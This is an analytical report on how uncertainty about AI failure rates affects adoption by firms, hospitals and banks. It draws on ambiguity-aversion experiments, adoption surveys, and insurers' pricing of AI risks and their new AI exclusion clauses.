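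People share more personal data than their stated concern for privacy would suggest, a gap known as the "privacy paradox". Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, tested whether such choices come from temptation or from a reasonable response to uncertainty, and found that uncertainty about the risk explained them better. Evidently, then, uncertainty about a service's risks does not always keep people from using it.

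People may also fail to notice that they don't know the odds. In *Privacy and Rationality in Individual Decision Making*, another report on the 2004 survey, Acquisti and Grossklags (2005) asked respondents for a range that they were 95% sure contained the number of Americans affected by identity theft in 2003. Almost two-thirds gave a range that was too narrow, and nearly three-quarters of those underestimated the danger. An adopter who is wrongly sure that an AI tool is safe perceives no ambiguity, and so will not hesitate because of it.

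### Unlikely losses and likely ones

The students treated losses of privacy much as people treat losses of money. The pattern is reversed for gains. In a 2015 review of the experiments, Trautmann and van de Kuilen found that people tend to prefer known odds when a gain is likely and unknown odds when it is unlikely.

A common explanation is that people who are unsure of a probability act as if it were closer to the middle than their best guess. Suppose someone's best guess is that a loss has a 5% chance, but they act as if it were 10%. The ambiguous loss looks worse to them than a known 5% chance of the same loss, so they avoid it. If their best guess is 90% and they act as if it were 80%, the ambiguous loss looks better than a known 90% chance. For gains, the shift has the opposite effect, because a higher probability makes a gain more attractive.

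Doubt about the odds could have a proportionally large effect when AI failures are rare and severe. Suppose a hospital's best guess is that a tool will cause a million-dollar failure in one case out of 10,000, an expected loss of $100 a case. If doubt about that guess leads the hospital to act as if the rate were one in 1,000, the expected loss becomes $1,000 a case. The probability has risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the additional $900 could easily exceed what the tool saves per case.

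This is an extrapolation, though. The "unlikely" loss in Sachs and Schnurr's experiment had a one-in-ten chance, and students risked losing the privacy of a test score. Nobody can run a laboratory experiment in which participants face a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a patient. People may also treat a very small chance as zero and ignore the failure until it happens.

When failures are frequent and minor, the pattern predicts that a company that expects its chatbot to give many wrong answers may prefer not to measure how many. Sachs and Schnurr draw a similar conclusion about privacy. If users whose personal data is likely to be disclosed would rather not know the odds, firms will earn little by revealing them, and the law may need to require them to do so.

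People also differ in how they respond to ambiguity. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), participants reported the result of a private random draw, earning more for higher numbers but facing a fine if caught lying. When the rules for checking reports were clear, people cheated about as much with a machine auditor as with a human one. When the machine's rules were unclear, they exaggerated their results more on average. A cautious cheater would assume a high chance of detection and lie less. Some participants may have reasoned this way, since the unclear rules pushed people towards either complete honesty or maximum exaggeration. The experiment studied cheating rather than technology adoption, but it shows that an average can hide opposite responses.

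### Farmers and new seeds

Field studies of farmers come closer to a business decision. Researchers usually measure each farmer's attitude to known and unknown odds in a game played for money, then compare the results with what the farmer plants.

Engle-Warnick, Escobal and Laszlo (2011) found that small farmers in Peru who were more averse to ambiguity were less likely to plant more than one variety of their main crop, whereas aversion to ordinary risk did not predict the choice. Ross, Santos and Capon (2010) found that ambiguity-averse farmers in Laos took up a new kind of rice less intensively. Both results fit the idea that farmers know how their usual crop behaves in a bad year but not how a new one would.

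In *The Roles of Risk and Ambiguity in Technology Adoption*, a study of 191 grain farmers in the American Midwest, Barham, Chavas and colleagues (2014) found that ambiguity-averse farmers were quicker to adopt genetically modified corn. The corn resists insects, which removes much of the doubt about how much pests will damage the harvest. Ambiguity aversion had no such effect on the adoption of modified soy, which tolerates weedkiller but does not protect against insects. Risk aversion made little difference to the timing of adoption.

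These farmers were in much the same position as a hospital that doesn't know how many diagnoses its doctors miss. Suppose insects destroy between 0% and 30% of an ordinary crop, the farmer's best guess is 8%, and resistant seed costs the equivalent of 10% of the harvest. A farmer who acts on the best guess keeps the ordinary seed because 8% is less than 10%, while one who plans for the worst case switches to resistant seed to avoid a possible 30% loss.

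The Midwestern result qualifies the claim that ambiguity slows adoption. A bank that cannot tell how much fraud its current checks miss might adopt an AI fraud detector because its managers are averse to ambiguity. The same managers might refuse to let an AI system approve loans if they have decades of records on how their loan officers perform.

None of these studies assigned attitudes at random. Ambiguity-averse farmers may also be poorer, less educated or further from a seed merchant than their neighbours, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. The three studies are more informative together than separately, because the idea that ambiguity-averse people are generally slow to adopt or badly informed would not explain why they adopted the corn sooner.

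### Investors

In *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles*, Dimmock and colleagues (2016) tested whether ambiguity-averse Americans avoid the stock market, as theory predicts. They asked a representative sample questions based on Ellsberg's urns and compared the answers with respondents' investments. More ambiguity-averse people were less likely to own shares, kept a smaller part of their financial wealth in shares and were less likely to own foreign shares.

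Ambiguity-averse people were more likely, however, to own shares in the company they worked for. This is risky, because an employee whose company fails can lose both job and savings. The choice makes sense if people feel they understand their own employer better than unfamiliar companies. Ambiguity aversion then pushed them towards a risk they knew, or thought they knew. An organisation could make the same mistake by keeping a familiar system with a poor record because it cannot judge a new one.

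These findings support the participation models, but as a tendency rather than a strict rule. Ambiguity aversion makes real households somewhat less likely to own shares, but wealth, education and habit also matter. It explains part of the difference in ownership between households, but may explain only a small part of why so many own no shares.

Clearer information seems to make people more willing to invest when the odds are unknown. Fair Observer's *How ambiguity aversion affects investment choices* describes research in which better-educated and more financially literate investors were less averse to ambiguity. The researchers concluded that a person's aversion is much like a fixed preference and carries over from one kind of investment to another. They still expected clearer information about possible outcomes to bring more people into the stock market, because it reduces the ambiguity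 people perceive.

### From individuals to organisations

Most of this evidence concerns people spending their own money or risking their own data, usually for small stakes. Users of the shopping assistant could lose 60 cents. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool risks other people's health and a great deal of money, and lawyers and committees help it decide. Expertise does not reliably remove ambiguity aversion, but a committee might notice that it is holding the new tool to a stricter standard than the old procedure.

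The farm studies probably apply best to AI adoption. A Midwestern grain farm is a business making large purchases that affect it for a season or more. One person usually makes the decisions, so measuring that person's attitude toward unknown odds helps predict what the farm will do. Hospitals, where many people share the decision, have no equivalent measure.

Familiarity with a technology may affect adoption more than how uncertain its odds are. Heath and Tversky found in 1991 that people prefer to bet on subjects they know well, even when they think their chances are no better. A software company and a hospital could therefore agree on an AI model's likely failure rate from the same test results and still make different decisions, because the software company's managers feel competent to judge the model. A few months of supervised use might reduce the hospital's hesitation more than another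 set of published scores, even if the scores contained better evidence.

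## How much of the hesitation over AI comes from unknown risk?

The farm studies measured how each farmer felt about unknown odds. Official surveys of AI adoption ask firms for their reasons instead, and the answer closest to ambiguity is usually that the law is unclear.

*Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), takes its figures directly from the database of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Eurostat surveys firms with at least ten employees, excluding those in farming, mining and finance. In 2025, 11.1% of all firms covered by the survey had considered AI but did not use it. Of these, 53.6% said that the legal consequences were unclear, though even more cited a lack of expertise. The firms concerned about the law were only about 5.9% of all firms, which makes the survey weaker evidence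 that ambiguity keeps firms out than the 53.6% suggests.

Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* gives the 2025 figures for medium-sized and large firms as shares of all firms in each size group.

| Reason for not using AI, 2025 | Firms that had considered AI | All firms | Firms with 50–249 employees | Firms with 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.3% | 7.8% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
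| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 5.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Privacy and data protection | 52.7% | 5.8% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |

(In the column for all firms, only the figure for expertise comes from Eurostat. The others follow from the first column and the size of the group.)

The 53.6% describes firms that considered AI and turned it down, so it is a better guide to why such firms hesitate than to how far clearer law would raise adoption across the economy. The 5.9% is more useful for that second question because about 69% of firms neither use AI nor have ever considered it, and clearer law would give most of them no new reason to start. Among the 31% that use AI or have considered it, about one in five decided against it and cited unclear law. Firms could give several reasons, so even that share is probably an upper limit on how many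 would have adopted AI if the law had been clear.

Some 2024 figures are also cited as 2025 figures. A Eurostat overview article that uses data extracted in December 2025 gives 52.5% for unclear law and 48.8% for privacy, but both are 2024 values. Treating them as 2025 values makes little difference for unclear law but hides a four-percentage-point rise in concern about privacy.

Unclear law mostly concerns who will have to pay for a failure. Eurostat's list of reasons, which AllThatStats reproduces in part, also includes incompatible systems, poor data and ethics, but not uncertainty about how often the technology fails. A firm with that worry might tick "lack of expertise", "unclear legal consequences" or nothing.

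### Adoption rose while the law stayed unclear

The share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*. Part of the rise came from Eurostat counting eight technologies in 2025 instead of seven. Even so, many firms started using AI that year, while the share of hesitant firms that cited unclear law rose only slightly, from 52.5% to 53.6%.

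Unclear law could still be holding back some firms while adoption grows quickly among the rest. That stable share doesn't rule this out, because Eurostat asks only firms that don't use AI, and the mix of those firms changes as others adopt it. Suppose 100 firms are considering AI and 50 of them worry about the law. If 20 of the unworried firms adopt it, the worried share of the remaining firms rises from 50% to 62.5%, though nobody has become more worried.

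The rules were also still changing. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets extra obligations for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. The AI Council at BCCI reports that the EU's institutions signed an amendment in July 2026 that defers those obligations.

Firms may hesitate more over how far to use AI than over whether to use it. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries. Around 70% reported some use of AI in 2025, but only 7% called their use significant. Most surveys count a firm as a user if it lets staff draft emails with a chatbot but keeps AI away from customers' money, and they don't record what is holding it back.

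(Adoption rates depend heavily on who answers and how the question defines use. The UK's Office for National Statistics, ONS, cites surveys of senior executives in which 78% of US firms and 71% of UK firms reported using AI.)

### Reasons in the United States and Britain

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of American businesses using AI ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, while 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. These figures are not safely comparable with those from earlier years because in November 2025 the bureau changed its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function.

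The bureau also asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months why. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the answers for that state, where adoption rates are close to the national average. Firms could choose more than one answer. About 63% said that AI did not apply to their business, roughly 22% lacked knowledge about AI, and roughly 22% had concerns about privacy or security. Only 7% mentioned cost, and 6% mentioned a lack of skilled workers.

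The firms most likely to be struggling with unknown odds may be missing from these answers. According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 22% of American firms did not know whether they would be using AI in six months. A firm waiting for better information belongs in that group, but the bureau asked only firms that had ruled AI out for their reasons. The response rate was also low. About 10% of firms replied, or some 117,000 businesses, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

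Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 3,500 firms in early 2025 for *AI Adoption Research* and found that 16% used AI and 51% did not see it as relevant to them. Of the firms that named unclear regulation as a barrier, 72% called it significant. DSIT also interviewed 100 of the firms at more length, and most said their doubts about trusting AI had not prevented or delayed its use, though some non-users wanted the technology to become more established first.

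If fear of errors often stopped projects at the last moment, firms would regularly adopt less AI than they forecast. TechInformed describes a US government paper that compares firms' forecasts with their later use of AI. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Forecasts made in 2023 had been too optimistic. The recent figures are totals, so some firms may have abandoned their plans while others adopted AI unexpectedly, but the figures show no sign of widespread last-minute retreat.

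### The claim that 60% of leaders slowed down

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) states that about 60% of business leaders have intentionally slowed AI projects because of concerns about errors and malfunctions. The report, whose authors include insurers, argues for more AI insurance and links the figure to firms' stated demand for it.

The figure comes from *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (Apotheker, 2026), a World Economic Forum article by the chief marketing officer of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The article attributes it to chief executives, not to business leaders in general. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) describes the underlying survey of 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives, at companies with yearly revenue of at least $100 million. The claim therefore rests on the answers of about 380 people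 who run large companies, and it cannot explain why a small clinic or a family firm does not use AI.

BCG's slides give the wording of most of the questions but not this one. The wording matters because a chief executive who added two weeks of testing could agree with the statement, and so could one who cancelled a project. "Concerns over potential errors" also covers both known risk and ambiguity. An executive who knows that a chatbot gets 3% of its answers wrong has good reason to worry about errors, but faces no ambiguity about how often they occur.

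The same companies still planned to double their spending on AI, from 0.8% of revenue in 2025 to 1.7% in 2026, and 94% said they would keep investing even if it did not pay off within a year. When BCG asked respondents for their three main worries, 41% chose a lack of control or understanding of AI decisions, the option closest to ambiguity. That share had fallen seven points from the year before, while the share choosing technological failure had risen six points to 38%.

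Resistance to pressure from above may also explain some of the slowing. TechIntelPro's *BCG Survey Reveals AI Implementation Gap Between CEOs and Boards* (2026) reports a separate BCG survey in which 61% of chief executives said their boards wanted to move faster than they themselves thought prudent. The 60% claim is decent evidence that worries about errors affect the pace of AI projects in large companies, but poor evidence that unknown odds keep companies from adopting AI.

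### Medicine, law and banking

Surveys of whole economies provide little information about decisions where a mistake could ruin someone's life. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in the United States: six in medicine, two in law, four in journalism and four in public health or welfare. Some were practitioners and others researchers who worked closely with them. The interviews covered whether professionals choose to use the AI tools their organisations already provide.

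Interviewees repeatedly raised uncertainty about liability. One said that responsibility for a harmful recommendation might fall on the company that made the model, its programmer, the health system that bought it, or the doctor who made the final decision. Another said that a doctor who pays for expensive malpractice insurance does not want instructions from an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away". In law, some vendors promise to compensate firms for losses from a chatbot's errors, but an interviewee pointed out that the lawyer still answers to the client.

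The study's interviewees in law, journalism and the public sector described using AI to search and sort large collections of documents. Those in medicine said that doctors seldom use it to review patients' histories, even though it could save a lot of time. Lawyers face serious penalties if they miss a document or expose a client's secrets, but they know their duties fairly well. Yu and Talwalkar found that the consequences for doctors remain unclear.

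That difference would be expected if ambiguity matters more than risk, but it could have other causes. Interviewees in medicine also doubted that the tools added anything to the validated methods doctors already have, and lawyers can do the same work more cheaply for clients who pay by the hour. The study interviewed two people from law and six from medicine, so it can suggest explanations but cannot measure how much each matters.

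Interviewees were more comfortable with AI when mistakes were easy to see. One who used it to write spreadsheet formulas noted that a wrong formula fails to work. Visible errors also let people estimate how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a clinic checks 300 AI-written notes over a few weeks and finds mistakes in six. It can then be 95% confident that the error rate is between about 0.7% and 4.3%.

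Suppose a diagnostic tool misses a dangerous tumour once in 10,000 cases. A hospital that checks 300 cases will probably find no misses, but that would rule out only miss rates above about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a miss. It would also need to learn of every miss, and a missed tumour may be discovered only a year later at another hospital. The risk of rare, severe errors therefore stays ambiguous for longer, even when the hospital measures carefully.

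Doctors seem to choose their uses of AI according to the stakes. An interviewee said that most AI in medical practice deals with "low-stakes problems such as resource utilization or administrative work". But the same task can be riskier in some jobs than in others. Drafting is fairly safe in a marketing department, where an editor can fix a bad sentence, but it can be riskier in a law firm. Trout and colleagues cite a leading firm's statement in April 2026 that AI "hallucinations" (invented content) had created errors in a court filing.

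Credit decisions fall somewhere in between. A bank learns which approved borrowers fail to repay, though often only after years. It never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so it can't tell how often it wrongly turns people away, however long it keeps records. American lenders must also give applicants specific reasons for a refusal. If an AI system can't supply those reasons, a bank may reject it because of a known legal problem rather than an ambiguous risk.

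Banks are not avoiding AI in general. In May 2026, 33.9% of American firms in finance and insurance used it, compared with 19.8% of all firms, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the rate at 50% to 60% for very large firms in finance, information and professional services. In BCG's survey, financial institutions planned to spend 2.0% of their revenue on AI in 2026, healthcare companies 1.6%, and industrial and property companies 0.8%.

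These figures do not include what the banks use AI for. Across all American adopters, the most common uses are sales and marketing (52%), business strategy (45%) and IT (41%). A bank that writes advertisements with AI counts as an adopter even if it bans AI from loan decisions. If ambiguity matters mainly for rare and severe errors, its effect would appear in the uses that banks and hospitals avoid, which most surveys do not record.

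DSIT found that 32% of British firms expected significant barriers to using AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, compared with 18% for tools that generate text. Among firms that already used AI, 85% used text tools and only 7% used agents. This is consistent with firms being more cautious when nobody checks each output before it takes effect. However, DSIT thinks few firms used agents probably because they were very new in early 2025.

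### Other explanations

The strongest rival explanation is a lack of expertise, which ranks first in both the Eurostat and ECB surveys. In an OECD survey described by The Next Web, half of small and medium-sized firms called it their main barrier, while 26% said they could not understand the digital rules that applied to them. A firm with nobody to install an AI system will go without it even if the firm knows the system's failure rate.

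But expertise affects how much ambiguity a firm perceives. One of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees said that clinicians who know little about machine learning struggle to "judge what's a really good model". Two hospitals could receive the same test results, and the one with a good data scientist might conclude that the failure rate is between 1% and 4%, while the other couldn't estimate it at all. The second hospital would tell Eurostat that it lacks expertise. Some of the 70% who gave that answer may therefore be avoiding ambiguity, but the survey doesn't show how many.

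Cost and poor integration have little to do with unknown odds. About 5.7% of medium-sized EU firms cited cost and 6.4% cited incompatible systems, compared with 7.5% that cited unclear law. Several of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees complained that AI tools fitted badly into their daily work, a serious obstacle for a doctor who is short of time.

Weak returns may explain why so many firms stop at light use. In DSIT's survey, 77% of firms using AI had seen no change in revenue. The ECB study found no significant overall difference in productivity between users and non-users, although users in technology sectors reported gains. In another BCG survey, of 152 chief executives, more than half complained of a missing link between AI and profit.

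Doubt is also more likely to prevent adoption when returns are low. The hospital in the earlier example broke even at a 5% chance of failure, so it adopted its diagnostic tool once tests put the chance between 1% and 4%. If the tool brings in only $0.5 million a year instead of $1 million, the break-even point falls to 2.5%, and a hospital that plans for the worst case of 4% rejects the tool. Its managers could truthfully blame either the poor return or the remaining doubt, because raising the return or reducing the doubt enough would change their decision.

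The risk of professional blame can keep people from using AI even when they know all the odds. Suppose a tool reduces serious errors from ten to six in every 10,000 cases. Doctors who follow the usual procedure are reprimanded for one error in ten, because colleagues accept that such errors happen, while those who follow the tool are reprimanded for half. They can expect one reprimand per 10,000 cases without the tool and three with it, so a doctor who wants to avoid reprimands will refuse a tool that would help patients. Better information about the failure rate would not change that, but a rule protecting doctors who use approved tools might.

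An interviewee in public health gave this explanation some support, saying people can usually justify a human mistake but an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain. Another interviewee thought judges might avoid AI because a wrong decision could hurt them at the next election. Blame and ambiguity can also combine, since doctors who do not know how a court would treat their use of AI may assume the worst.

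### How to isolate ambiguity

Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment with users of a shopping assistant, and researchers could run a similar one with firms. Suppose a vendor has tested a tool on 10,000 cases and found 200 failures, a rate of 2%. The researchers would show this result to half of the firms, chosen at random. The plausible range for the true failure rate would then be about 1.7% to 2.3%. The other firms would see only a sample of 200 of those cases, containing four failures. The rate is still 2%, but the plausible range widens to about 0.5% to 5%. If the price and contract are identical and fewer firms in the second group adopt the tool, the weaker information explains the difference.

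The researchers should also ask every firm for its best estimate of the failure rate. Firms that see only the small sample might guess 3%, perhaps because they suspect the vendor of hiding something, and would then be reacting partly to a higher expected risk. The researchers could show a third group solid evidence of a 4% failure rate to measure how strongly firms react to known risk. To test the effect of ambiguity about who pays, they could vary the contract so that the adopter bears exactly half of any loss in some cases, and somewhere between none and all of it in others. If the product is a medical tool, every hospital would have to receive the full results before using the tool on patients.

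In a simpler experiment in the ECB study's December 2025 survey, researchers told randomly chosen firms how much their competitors had invested in AI. About 80% of firms had underestimated the share of their competitors that used AI, by 18 percentage points on average. Firms that received the information raised their planned investment by nearly two percentage points, Cyprus Mail reports.

That result shows that information alone can change firms' plans, but it doesn't show that the information worked by reducing ambiguity. A manager who learns that rivals are investing might conclude that AI is safer than it seemed, that it is more profitable, or that the firm is falling behind. The ECB also measured plans rather than purchases.

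An experiment on failure rates would need nearly 400 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in adoption from 50% to 40% due to ambiguity. Recruiting that many hospitals would be difficult because they rarely buy expensive diagnostic systems and decide by committee. It would be much easier to recruit dental practices or small lenders choosing a cheap tool, and the ECB's panel of about 6,000 firms would be large enough to test several versions of the experiment at once.

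## Why do insurers struggle to price AI failures, and what do they cover?

A firm that cannot tell how often an AI system will fail could pay an insurer to take on the loss. But the insurer has to estimate the same unknown odds, and the people who set premiums charge extra for that uncertainty.

*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports surveys of actuaries (who calculate expected losses), underwriters (who decide which risks to accept and at what price) and reinsurers (who insure insurers). All three groups asked for higher premiums when a risk was ambiguous. In the survey of underwriters, which the researchers published separately with Spranca in 1995, the risk was an earthquake with a yearly chance of one in 100 or one in 200. Average premiums were 43% to 77% higher when both the chance and the size of the loss were uncertain than when experts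 agreed on both. Uncertainty about only one raised premiums by less.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked American insurance professionals to price cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires using experts' risk estimates. The experts either agreed on a probability, agreed only on a range, or gave precise figures that conflicted. The insurers charged more in both ambiguous cases than when the experts agreed on a probability. For floods and hurricanes, they charged most when the experts' figures conflicted, but for fires they charged most when the experts agreed on a range. AI failures probably resemble hurricanes, since experts disagree about the risk and one failure could affect many customers.

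These prices were hypothetical, and a real insurer that adds 77% may lose the customer to a rival. But an insurer that doesn't mind ambiguity can still have good reason to add a margin. Suppose the true chance of a $20 million loss is 2%, and three insurers estimate it at 1%, 2% and 3%. The insurer with the 1% estimate offers the lowest price and wins the contract. If it adds 30% for costs and profit, it collects $260,000 a year and can expect to pay out $400,000. An insurer that knows its estimates are uncertain should therefore expect to win mainly the contracts it has priced too low.

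### What the hospital would pay

The premium for insuring the hospital against a $20 million AI failure depends on whether the insurer assumes a yearly chance of failure of 2% (the best estimate), 8% (the worst credible figure), or something in between.

| Basis of the premium | Expected claims | Premium, with 30% for costs | Hospital's gain after the premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance | $0.40m | $0.52m | +$0.48m |
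| 2% chance, plus the underwriters' extra 43% to 77% | $0.40m | $0.74m to $0.92m | +$0.26m to +$0.08m |
| 4% chance | $0.80m | $1.04m | −$0.04m |
| 8% chance | $1.60m | $2.08m | −$1.08m |

At 8%, expected claims alone exceed the tool's value. The hospital could still afford the extra premium that underwriters asked for in the earthquake survey, so an ordinary dislike of ambiguity would make the policy expensive but still possible to buy. The deal fails if the insurer sets its price near the top of a wide range of estimates.

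Better evidence helps the insurer less than it helps the hospital. Once tests put the chance of failure between 1% and 4%, the hospital was willing to adopt the tool uninsured. An insurer that assumed the worst case would still charge $1.04 million, because it has to add its own costs, and the hospital would reject the policy.

The insurer could keep the premium at $0.52 million by capping its payout at $5 million, since 8% of $5 million, plus 30%, is $0.52 million. This would not reassure the hospital, which would expect to lose $0.72 million a year with that policy and $0.60 million without it if the chance really is 8%.

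### When policies share one cause

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, and each customer has a 2% chance a year of losing $1 million. The insurer can expect to pay $20 million a year on average. If the failures are independent, its annual losses should exceed about $32 million only once in 200 years. If all the customers use the same model and only fail together, it would pay $1 billion about once in 50 years and nothing in other years.

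The European Union uses the one-in-200-year loss to decide how much capital an insurer must hold. After collecting $20 million in premiums, this insurer would need another $12 million if failures were independent, and another $980 million if they shared a cause. If investors want an 8% annual return on that capital, each premium rises by about $1,000 in the first case and $78,000 in the second. Before expenses, a policy would then cost about $21,000 in the first case and $98,000 in the second, although the customer's chance of a loss is the same in both.

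The insurer could reduce the problem by choosing customers who use different models. If three models each served a third of the customers and failed independently, the one-in-200-year loss would fall to about $333 million. That is still ten times the loss if each customer's failures were independent. An insurer cannot spread its customers much further, because more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues.

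Insurers can also miss a small shared risk. Suppose each customer's 2% chance of failure consists of a 1.9% chance of failing alone and a 0.1% chance that everyone fails together. The one-in-200-year loss barely changes, but one year in 1,000 would cost the insurer $1 billion.

It is unknown how much risk is shared among customers who use the same AI model. A defect that makes the model misread medical scans would not hurt a law firm that uses it to search contracts, but a security flaw might hurt both. An insurer therefore faces ambiguity about how often failures will happen and how many customers they will affect at the same time. The number affected at once can matter more for how much capital the insurer needs.

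### Nine tests of insurability

Insurers have a standard checklist for new risks, which Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applies it to generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code. The Geneva Association, a group of insurance chief executives, published the report.

| Criterion | What insurers want | Difficulty with generative AI |
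|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without testing, nobody can tell whether errors are random |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the largest loss | Faulty code, or errors in healthcare or finance, could cause enormous losses |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and damage to reputation can make single incidents very costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Data are scarce, but should be sufficient in the medium term |
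| Information asymmetry | The customer knows little that the insurer does not | Insurers struggle to check how firms use and control AI |
| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover the costs and customers can afford them | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms most |
| Acceptable cover limits | Policies pay enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to promise large sums |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content raises ethical objections |
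| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

In a summary of the work, Jia and colleagues single out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the most serious problems. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, replaces average loss with loss frequency in its opening judgments, though its later discussion gives the correct three. The difference matters because data on frequency will build up as firms report losses, but no amount of data will shrink a loss that is too big for insurers to pay.

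CSIS cites four cases to show how widely the size of losses varies: the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives, Google faced a $110 million defamation claim, the AI developer Anthropic reached a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and Air Canada owed 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's mistake. CSIS attributes all four to one kind of failure, a system that confidently generates false content. But criminals used the deepfake to steal from Arup, and Anthropic settled over its use of pirated books. An insurer that covered only chatbots' false promises to customers would face a much narrower range of losses, so "AI" may be too broad a category to price.

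Information asymmetry seems harder to overcome. An insurer can inspect a factory's sprinklers, but it cannot easily check whether a hospital's doctors still read the scans that the AI has marked as normal. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, found that most were relying on opinion instead of data and that underwriters collected little information about customers' use of AI. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers should require audits, certificates and incident reports as conditions of cover.

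Jia and colleagues rate older kinds of AI, which classify or predict within a narrow task, as relatively insurable, though they call their ratings subjective. A tool that only marks suspicious areas on a scan may therefore be easier to insure than one that writes the diagnosis.

### What buyers say they want

The same report describes a survey of 600 people who choose or influence their company's insurance, 100 in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% wanted cover for losses from generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

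The survey excluded firms that did not use generative AI or had not bought insurance in the previous three years, so it measures demand among insured users, not among firms that stay away from AI. Jia and colleagues themselves found the willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. The question also did not specify how much cover the extra money would buy. A firm that spends $100,000 a year on insurance would pay another $10,000. With a 2% chance of loss and 30% added for costs, that would cover a loss of only about $385,000.

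More than 60% of firms with over 50 employees believed that their existing policies covered AI. Some may have been right, but it is hard to know because most of their policies would not have mentioned AI.

Interest in insurance was highest among heavy users and firms that had already suffered a severe AI failure, which Jia and colleagues see as a possible sign of adverse selection. But heavy use is a problem for an insurer only if the insurer cannot observe it. An insurer that knows how many decisions a bank hands to AI can charge per decision, as car insurers charge per mile driven.

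### Exclusions filed and exclusions in use

Most insurance for AI losses is silent cover, meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. If an AI system injures someone, the customer argues that the policy covers injuries, and the insurer may reply that it never agreed to cover this kind. In February 2026, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded that insurers selling general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property, "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

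Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use three standard exclusions, which are clauses that remove AI losses from a policy. They come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording and belongs to the data company Verisk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for the personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes injury and damage from cover for products and finished work.

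*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) points out that all three forms are optional. An insurer that wants to use one normally files it with the regulator in each state. Once the form is in force there, the insurer may attach it to policies, usually at renewal. Customers lose cover only when the insurer attaches the form to their policy.

Many figures in the press describe the earlier steps. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a count by Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. The company found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. An insurance group that files one form in 40 states can produce 40 records, and a record can be in force without any customer having the exclusion. The headline of *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL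 policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes these records as policies, which the count does not support.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions. It also cites the news site The Information, which found in April 2026 that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. AIG, which filed for an exclusion, has said it has no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who spoke to Jergler, expects insurers to start using the forms soon.

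By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through general liability policies and through errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. It is still unclear how many customers have lost cover. Each state regulator sees only its own filings, and CSIS notes that no institution has a national picture of the gaps.

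How much cover a business loses also depends on how an exclusion is worded. The insurer W.R. Berkley filed an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a patient falls in a hospital corridor and sues, and the patient's lawyer alleges that AI scheduling software had left the ward short of nurses. The insurer could refuse to pay even if the software had nothing to do with the fall. The ISO forms apply only to generative AI and require some link between the AI and the harm, but the link can be thin. Rosanes quotes Trades Coverage's head of research, who thinks a contractor could lose cover for a claim after using AI for a single estimate on the job.

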